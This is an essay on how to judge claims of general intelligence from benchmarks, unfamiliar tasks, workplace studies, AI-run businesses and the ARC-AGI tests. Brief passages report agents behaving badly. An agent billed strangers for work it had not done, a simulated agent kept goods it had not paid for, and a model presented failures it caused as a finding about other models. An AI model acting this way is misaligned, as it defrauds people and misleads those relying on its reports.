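*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim that language models only reuse surface patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. The researchers invented language tasks whose correct answers would look very improbable in ordinary text. They described each language in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran every task 50 times on each of GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, one of which has the model reason at length before answering.

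One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary story, an ordinary story after seeing a list of the pairs, and a story in a language made from the pairs. If the models were only echoing their prompts, the last two stories would contain the rare pairs about equally often. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs when it had only seen the list and 57% when it had to use them. Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, hardly used them.

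In another set, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with "-qw". When also told that the two verbs should have unrelated meanings, all five models chose less similar pairs. This differs from ordinary writing, where neighbouring verbs usually relate to the same topic.

The hardest tasks required translation between two invented systems with about 15 rules. The ending "-qw", for example, marked the past in one system and the future in the other, so copying it gave the wrong tense. All five models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. In another version, built mostly from digits and punctuation, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen sometimes got the whole translation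 right.

Success on unfamiliar tasks is good evidence against the claim that models only reuse surface patterns, because a few clear exceptions are enough to refute that claim. Such success is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because running one task 50 times measures only how consistently a model performs that task.

The results also show that a score on a familiar task can be a poor predictor of performance on an unfamiliar one. OLMo scores 87.6% on GSM8K but had no measurable success on the digits-and-punctuation language. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. The new task may also have been hard because models process text in chunks, and strings of odd punctuation break into far more chunks than English does.

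The researchers explained the rules to the models in all of these tasks. A further step is to test whether a system can find the rules by trial and error. Chollet mentions two competitions that moved in this direction, the Animal-AI Olympics and the General Video Game AI competition, which tested agents on tasks or games they had not seen. The ARC-AGI series also includes games with unexplained rules. Even there, a system may have practised exploring other games. That skill is useful and general if it works widely, but narrow if it works only in games built by the same people.

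### Unfamiliar to whom?

Outsiders usually don't know what a leading model was trained on, so calling a task "out of distribution" is often a guess. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large public collections of training text for 19 phrases from their tasks and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. This suggests that OLMo, whose developers publish its training data, hadn't seen the tasks, but it is only indirect evidence about GPT-4o. A phrase search also can't show whether a model was trained on other invented languages.

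A pass is much weaker evidence of general intelligence if developers may have secretly trained the system for such tasks. In the invented example of an unfamiliar task, a generally intelligent system passed with probability 0.9 and other systems with probability 0.05, a likelihood ratio of 18. Suppose that secret training would raise the other systems' probability of passing to 0.8.

| Chance that the task really was unfamiliar | Chance that a system without general intelligence passes | Likelihood ratio for a pass | A 10% prior becomes |
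|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 18 | 67% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 7.2 | 44% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 2.1 | 19% |

A 10% chance that the system was secretly trained on the task cuts the likelihood ratio for a success by more than half. The evidence from a failure is less sensitive to this possibility. A failure divides the odds of general intelligence by 9.5 if the task was certainly unfamiliar, and by almost 6 if there was an even chance of secret training.

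Researchers can measure unfamiliarity without looking at the training data. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) grades distorted pictures by how much the distortion changes people's accuracy. Halving the contrast or turning a picture upside down clearly changed accuracy, while one mild distortion did not. This puts every machine on the same scale, but a picture that is hard for people may be routine for a network trained on upside-down pictures.

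Another response is to generate tasks from so many possible combinations of rules that no developer could cover them all. If an invented language has 15 rules with four options each, there are 4¹⁵, or about a billion, possible languages, and one chosen at random will almost certainly not have appeared in a model's training. That training may have included each of the 60 options, though, so success shows that the model can combine familiar parts but doesn't show that it can handle a new kind of rule.

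### What a perfect score proves

Even if the tasks are unfamiliar, a finite number of successes leaves room for failure. Suppose a system solves all of 120 tasks drawn at random from a large supply. If its true failure rate is *f*, the probability of this is (1 − *f*)¹²⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/120} \approx 0.025$$

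If a system passes all 120 unfamiliar tasks, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most about 2.5% of such tasks. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer. With one failure in 120, the limit rises to about 3.9%. Likewise, a system that fails all 120 has a success rate of at most about 2.5%, at least with that harness and budget.

The limit applies only to tasks drawn in the same way. Suppose the 120 tasks consist of 20 from each of six families, such as card games or map puzzles. We then have only six examples for predicting how the system would do in a new family, and the limit becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. Even that limit assumes that the six families are a random sample from a larger list. We can't use these 120 tasks to calculate a limit on the failure rate in office work or surgery.

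### The no-free-lunch theorems

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that general intelligence is impossible. These theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show that all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a system has learned the answers to many yes-or-no questions and has three left to answer. If all eight possible sets of answers to those three are equally likely, any method of guessing gets 1.5 right on average, whatever the system learned before.

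No method beats every other on all conceivable problems, and a system can learn from experience only if the world has some regularity to learn. Success on tested tasks therefore does not logically guarantee success on others.

The theorems allow one system to be far more capable than another in the real world, where the possible answers are not equally likely. Objects keep falling, and words usually mean what they meant yesterday. If every possible future were equally likely, a surgeon's thousand successful operations would be no evidence about the next one. Chollet limits "generality" to tasks within human experience, and notes that even a system able to do any task practical in our universe would fall short of "any task at all" in the theorems' sense. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by giving simple environments more weight.

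The theorems explain why adding domains to a test is never equivalent to testing every domain. Even if a benchmark grows from 10 domains to 100, generalizing from its results requires assuming that untested domains resemble the tested ones, and the results can't prove that assumption.

### Why variety still counts

Tests on unfamiliar tasks can provide strong evidence of general intelligence, even if they can't prove it. A system that succeeds in one surprising domain may have been specially prepared for it. That explanation becomes less believable if the system also succeeds at an invented language, an unfamiliar game and a kind of repair job that its developers had never considered, because it would have needed special preparation for each one.

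The strength of this argument depends on whether the successes could share a narrow cause. Suppose a generally intelligent system passes each of five tests with probability 0.9 and a narrow system passes each with probability 0.3. If the results are independent, the general system is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely to pass all five. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the narrow system's developers prepared it for all five tests, raising its probability of passing each to 0.9. The ratio falls to about 9.6, and adding more tests covered by the same preparation could not raise it above 10.

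A likelihood ratio of ten is still enough to raise a 10% belief above 50%, so critics who dismiss varied successes altogether are wrong. But once a test covers several domains, ruling out a leak that affects all of them can strengthen the evidence more than adding another domain. Reynolds similarly recommends repeating a finding at a new level, such as another family of questions or another time period, to see whether it holds under the change that matters.

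### Building a better test

The makers of a good test publish a plan before they see any results. The plan should include how they will draw the tasks, how many attempts each system gets, what will count as success, and what each rival explanation predicts. Otherwise, they can wait for the results and then call the tasks a model failed unfamiliar and the ones it passed ordinary.

The tasks should stay private, but a company that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see them. The test makers therefore need either a firm agreement that the company will not keep the tasks or a fresh set for each test.

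For the same number of tasks, many small families are better than a few large ones. If a system solves both tasks in each of 60 randomly chosen families, the upper limit on the share of new families in which it would fail a task is about 5%, compared with 39% if it solves all 20 tasks in each of six families. The results should include the worst families as well as the average, since *On the Measure of a Model* treats generality as both consistency and breadth. Miller and colleagues similarly scored each model on its worst region in the satellite pictures.

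People who have never seen the tasks should take the test under the same conditions as the system. Their answers would reveal ambiguous questions like those in the GSM-Symbolic dispute, and would show whether a low machine score is unusual. Chollet adds that the test should not depend on knowledge that only people acquire, or on speed, which favours machines. Each unfamiliar task should also have a familiar counterpart with the same format and harness. If the system fails both, the format may be the cause.

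A test on unfamiliar tasks should record how many examples, attempts and actions, and how much computing, each success took. Suppose two systems both reach 80% on a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. Under Chollet's definition, the first system is far more intelligent, provided that both started with similar knowledge. Reporting scores after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds would show this difference and let readers compare the systems with people who had played the same number of rounds.

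## From test scores to real work

Even the best test on unfamiliar tasks comes with instructions and a scoring rule. At work, people often have to decide what the goal is, keep a project on course for weeks, and avoid mistakes that cost money. Social scientists call a test's ability to reflect such conditions ecological validity. Bean and colleagues want benchmark makers to give it more attention, because scores keep improving while real applications are much less effective.

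### How sound studies can lead to a false conclusion

Suppose a model gets a high score on a legal benchmark. A software company concludes that the model reasons well about law and builds a research tool on it. A law firm buys the tool and expects its lawyers to catch any remaining errors. Reynolds uses "projectibility" to mean whether the evidence justifies a particular step in such a chain, and argues that the chain can fail even if every study in it is sound.

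Real legal research tools show how a step can go wrong. In a 2025 evaluation cited by Reynolds, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) on more than 17% of queries for both the LexisNexis and the Thomson Reuters tools, and incomplete answers from Thomson Reuters on more than 60%. Vendors advertised the tools as free of hallucinations because they draw on trusted legal databases, but a reliable database doesn't guarantee that a tool will find the right case or describe it correctly.

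Reynolds proposes an audit that compares the two ends of each step in five fields. The main example is an imaginary Ontario firm that wants an AI assistant to draft memos on employment law.

| Field | What the benchmark tested | What the firm needs to know about |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model on its own | The model, a legal database, the firm's instructions and a lawyer's review |
| Population | Questions that come with all the relevant text | Real requests about dismissal terms and notice periods |
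| Conditions | A fixed prompt and no search | Live searches of the firm's database |
| Outcome | Share of questions answered correctly | Errors left in the final memo |
| Period | The day of the test | The next six months |

The two columns differ in every row, though both could be called "legal tasks", and each difference needs its own evidence. Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations. Neither study measures how often the assistant overlooks an important case. If that happens on 20% of requests and nobody checks for it, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously wrong.

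A chain can fail even when all five fields match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft contains an error, and Z whether the final memo does. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D = d, B)\, P(D = d \mid B)$$

One study might estimate how often systems with a given score make errors, which is the last term in the formula. Another might estimate how often errors survive review, averaged over all systems, but the formula needs that rate for systems with the given score.

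In an invented example, a weak system makes an error in 40 of 100 draft memos and a strong one in 10 of 100. Lawyers catch 45 of the 50 errors, or 90%. If they caught 90% of each system's errors, four bad memos would remain from the weak system and one from the strong system. But the weak system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, so the lawyers catch 39 of its 40 errors. The strong system mostly overlooks relevant cases, and they catch only 6 of its 10. The weak system ends up with one bad memo and the strong one with four, even though the error rates and the overall catch rate were accurate.

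A firm can avoid most of these problems by testing the whole process on its own work. In Reynolds's made-up results, 38 of 200 drafts about dismissal terms contain errors, and one still does after review. For notice periods, review reduces the number of drafts with errors only from 52 to 18. The firm could reasonably use the assistant for requests about dismissal terms but not for those about notice periods. Its study wouldn't show that the benchmark score predicted anything, because the firm would have to test several systems with different scores to show that.

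### Missing ability, missing tools and slow adoption

When a model with high scores disappoints at work, the cause matters. An AI agent may write a poor legal memo because it can't tell which court decision is binding, or because it has no access to the database that contains the decision. Or the memo may be good, but nobody saves any time because the firm's rules still require a lawyer to redo all the research.

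When an AI system fails at real work, the failure counts directly against its general intelligence only if the system lacked the ability to do the task. If it failed because it couldn't access a database it needed, a generally intelligent system would probably have failed too, so the failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence either way. A firm's slowness to change its rules is likewise evidence about the firm, not about the system's intelligence.

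It isn't always clear whether an agent failed because it lacked information or because it used poor judgement. An agent that makes up the contents of a missing file has done both, since a good employee would ask for the file. The most direct way to separate the causes is to give the agent what it was missing and run the task again.

### Writing code for real projects

The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified reject some correct fixes and accept some code that a real project wouldn't. METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review code that AI agents had written for the benchmark. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after METR used human-written code to adjust for inconsistency in their decisions. Their acceptance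 rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to a summary on daily.dev.

Some of the rejected code was poorly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't do its main job. Failure at the main job suggests missing ability, but poor style may only mean that the agent didn't know the project's customs. A human developer would also normally get comments and try again, which these agents could not. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, so the study is more useful for interpreting SWE-bench scores than for judging what current models can do.

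METR has also measured whether AI helps people work faster. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2025) worried that people would read this finding as proof that AI was not generally capable, when its own research had found that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The two findings are compatible because the research on those tasks concerns an AI working alone, while this finding concerns a person who has to instruct the AI and check its work on a project they already know well.

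METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saves 4% of the time on 80 submitted tasks and 50% on 20 equally long tasks that developers held back. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, but the true average would be about 13%.

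Giving everyone the same task removes that problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which made them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that a newer model can be much more useful in real research, though it comes from a pilot with a single task.

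Some of the most relevant evidence is private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

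Faster coding doesn't necessarily mean a company produces more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and involved more comments.

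The delay looks like slow adoption, since a firm could hire more reviewers or reorganise their work. But a larger share of the code needed revision, so the quality of the agents' code may explain some of the delay. The study is weak evidence against the models' ability and stronger evidence that economic statistics will lag behind that ability.

### Professional work

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work come closer to measuring ability, because the models get the material they need. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee. A person who submitted any of the results would have had to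 revise or redo it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that the newer versions still fell short.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still crammed too much into its chart. Better access to information is unlikely to have prevented either mistake, so both are evidence of poor judgement.

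Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Scores will stay low on any test built from tasks that machines fail, including this one, so the list of removed tasks is worth reading alongside the scores.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model saves 65% of the labour, since someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. If mistakes take long enough to fix, a tool can be useless until it is very reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant saves two hours per task, but each error takes 50 hours to fix. It saves time overall only if its error rate is below 2/50, or 4%. It would still not be worth using if its accuracy improved from 80% to 95%, but it would be at 97%. Benchmark scores can therefore rise for years before they have much economic effect, and that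 effect can then come quite suddenly.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues gives figures for models from 2025. The best agent could automate 2.5% of the work and GPT-5 1.7%, although GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Work below a professional standard accounted for 45.6% of failures, and incomplete or malformed files for another 35.7%. Better software might fix some of the malformed files, but low-quality work is stronger evidence of missing ability. These results are too old to be good evidence about current models, but they show how far a model's performance on paid work can fall below its scores elsewhere.

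The choice of jobs matters too. OpenAI's GDPval aims to represent the economy broadly. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think this is a mistake because AI's impact is so uneven, as they explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology. It deliberately leaves out fields such as government and real estate.

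Kan and colleagues' approach suits following the most valuable uses of AI, while GDPval's broader selection is more relevant to OpenAI's economic definition of general intelligence. An average can mislead even on GDPx, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. A benchmark whose tasks resemble paid work also doesn't necessarily measure something new, since Zhu found that such benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own.

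### Fifteen small businesses

Running a business combines vague goals, many connected decisions and real losses. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs had three AI models each think up and run five businesses. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business started on November 30 with $1,000, a bank account, a website, a browser and email. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

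| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra won by doing very little. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thinks Astra based this decision more on pessimism than on data. Astra also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Claude sold funeral programmes and building-permit reports, but spent more on advertising than they brought in. About 1.7% of clicks on its adverts led to a sale, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

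The ranking itself means little. The $113 gap between Astra's and Claude's average losses has a standard error of about $88, so it could easily be due to chance. A ranking by revenue would also be accurate, but it would measure something different and put Claude first and Astra last.

The losses are also weaker evidence against general intelligence than they seem, because few people could start a profitable business in 77 hours under these rules. In an invented example, a generally intelligent system would make a profit 20% of the time and any other system 2% of the time. Five independent losses would then have a likelihood ratio of (0.8/0.98)⁵, or about 0.36, which would lower a 10% belief that the system is generally intelligent to about 4%. A single profit would instead raise that belief from 10% to 53%. How the agents lost money is more informative than the losses themselves, and turning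 away willing customers is a worse sign than finding few.

Agents behaved worse in a similar experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, and almost all of them chose to spend most of the time idle. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, which more tools would not have prevented. The researchers immediately cancelled the bills.

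Agents do much better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Each model starts with $500, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The simulation lasts much longer than 77 hours, the Astra it tested was an earlier version, and the model doesn't have to invent a business. The simulation may also reward conduct that wouldn't work for long in real life. GPT-6 Sol, which made about $14,400, kept goods it had not paid for, and real suppliers would probably stop delivering.

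But success has also carried over to a real vending business. An AI agent began running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025 and at first failed financially. Anthropic then gave it a browser for comparing suppliers, a way to collect payment before ordering, reminders and a manager. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so. The models also improved over that year, but missing tools probably explain part of the early failure.

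Limited memory is harder to classify. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent in Stockholm that hired staff, obtained permits and arranged suppliers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, suspects that the agent forgot orders once they no longer fitted in the text it could consider at one time. If a list of past orders would fix this, the agent lacked a tool, but if it would repeat its mistakes even with the list, it lacked the ability to learn from experience.

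### Large projects and expert users

Coding agents have succeeded at projects far larger than a typical benchmark task. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that in January 2026 the software company Cursor had a group of agents, powered by OpenAI's models, build a web browser over a week without human help. Many parts of a browser have to work together, so a model that could only solve short, separate problems would probably not get far. But the job was clearer than most because public standards specify much of what a browser should do, and the agents' models could also have learned from the code of existing browsers.

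Experienced users have also reported broad success on work of their own choosing. The publication Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used it on every practical task its writers could think of, processing more than 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text). They concluded that Astra was one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model for these particular tasks, so the success is more informative than another record on a famous benchmark. But it is hard to say how much more informative without a scoring rule or a comparison with human engineers. Expert users may also choose tasks that suit the model and give unusually clear instructions.

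Vague instructions aren't always a barrier either. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for a blog post, without specifying what. It produced a video with a twist ending that Mollick considered close to expert work. But such an open request lets the model choose something it does well, whereas Epoch AI's designers needed a chart that met a particular standard.

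Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He calls the model "almost" AGI, but it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most complete jobs, so a failed café is only weak evidence against his claim. The same failure matters more under OpenAI's economic definition, once missing tools and a short trial have been ruled out as the cause.

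## A full worked case, the ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

ARC-AGI is a series of three tests that AI systems at first failed badly and later did very well on. François Chollet published the first in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His foundation, ARC Prize, now runs the series. People have used the scores to argue both that general intelligence was close and that it was far away, and we can now check some of those arguments against later results.

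### Puzzles nobody can prepare for

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an invented example, every first grid has a blue shape to the left of a grey line, and every second grid adds the shape's mirror image in red on the right. The solver then gets a grid with a new blue shape and has two attempts to produce the matching second grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and there are ten colours.

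*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test aims to prevent anyone from preparing for any particular puzzle. People wrote all the puzzles, and each has its own rule. Solving them takes no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually have by the age of four, such as that an object stays the same object when it moves. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one.

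ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for practice and withholds two other sets. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which requires sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, where they could leak. It uses the fully private set only for the final scoring of competition entries. Contestants see only their semi-private scores while a competition is running, so they can't pick whichever version of their program does best on the private set.

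### Five years of low scores, then o3

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest test. Language models did worse, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a post by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Entries in that year's competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters using the examples in each new puzzle before it answers.

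In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within a computing limit of $10,000. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said readers should update all their intuitions about what AI could do. The set had only 100 puzzles, so the margins of error are about 8 and 6 points, but the low end of each range is still far above 5%.

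OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. That was within the rules, and OpenAI staff said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data. But ARC Prize hadn't tested a version trained without them, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the practice had helped.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same kind of grids, but a puzzle may require applying several rules in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on a typical puzzle, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored about 3%.

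At its highest effort setting, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini answered only 29 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 89% of those right. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* warns against reporting such figures as scores, because the unanswered puzzles were probably harder. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 89% to 26%.

### From 24% to 91%

The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents a puzzle. The team, from NVIDIA, had trained a 4-billion-parameter model on large numbers of synthetic puzzles and added test-time training. Commercial models scored higher but cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents a puzzle. It scored 54% at $31 a puzzle in a harness from the startup Poetiq that repeatedly checks and revises answers. By late December, Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2 for under $8 a puzzle,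 according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private set. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85%, the target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set for the contest's final year. The entries ran offline, so they could not use a large commercial model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a computing budget for competition entries of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle.

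Chen's result makes a high ARC-AGI-2 score much weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seemed in 2025. ARC Prize describes competition entries as purpose-built for its puzzles, and four such systems have now passed the target. Such a system may still contain ideas useful elsewhere, and other researchers can check because all the winning entries are open source.

### Tiny solvers and signs of overfitting

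Very small systems can also solve many of the puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, starts with a guess and improves it up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle, using no other data. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a single graphics card. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that took an hour and a half to train.

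A program can solve some ARC-AGI puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one such program, which looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle.

GPT-4o could translate, write code and answer questions on most subjects, but it scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model can't do any of those things, yet it scored 45%. Ranking the two by their ARC scores would put the far less general system first.

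The small systems do work out new rules from a handful of examples, which is part of what Chollet wanted to measure. But Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A system can therefore do well by recombining familiar concepts, and the test can't show whether it would cope with an unfamiliar one.

Large models may have been helped in a different way, by ARC data in their training. ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colour code that ARC puzzles use. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data.

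The paper also describes how a developer could overfit a model to the test without seeing any private puzzles, by training it on millions of synthetic ones. Almost any private puzzle would then resemble one the model had practised. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with leading models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

The colour code is good evidence that Gemini had met ARC puzzles, which isn't very surprising, since the public ones had been online since 2019. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of imitations, or how much any practice raised its score. The NVIDIA team's entry is clearer evidence that developers can prepare for this kind of puzzle, because synthetic puzzles were openly a large part of its method.

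### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. In an invented example, a player might discover that one key moves a small square, that certain tiles change the square's colour, and that the level ends when the square reaches a door of the same colour.

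Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To keep the games different, the designers asked whether a single program could solve two of them and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also had a program press buttons at random for up to a million moves, to check that nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

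The score, called relative human action efficiency, compares the number of moves a system needs for each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A system gets 100% only if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. A system that tries everything until something works therefore scores low, even if it eventually wins. This measure comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than counting correct answers does. But it leaves out how much the system practised on other games beforehand, which the definition includes. It also doesn't count how long the system thinks between moves.

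When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the test's creators thought this showed how far AI remained from human adaptability. They later studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed the low scores to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that figure "scandalous" for a model that did so well at mathematics and programming.

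### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's staff were also puzzled, and found part of the explanation in the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again for each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

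OpenAI changed both in its own harness, which kept the reasoning from earlier moves and replaced old material with a summary when the record grew too long. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company, without special settings, to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the two sides disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an outdated way of connecting to OpenAI's model. Identical treatment is reasonable for a ranking, but it is harder to defend as a test of whether a model can learn from experience, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. But a very capable player with that handicap would learn to write excellent notes, and the official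 harness does measure that skill.

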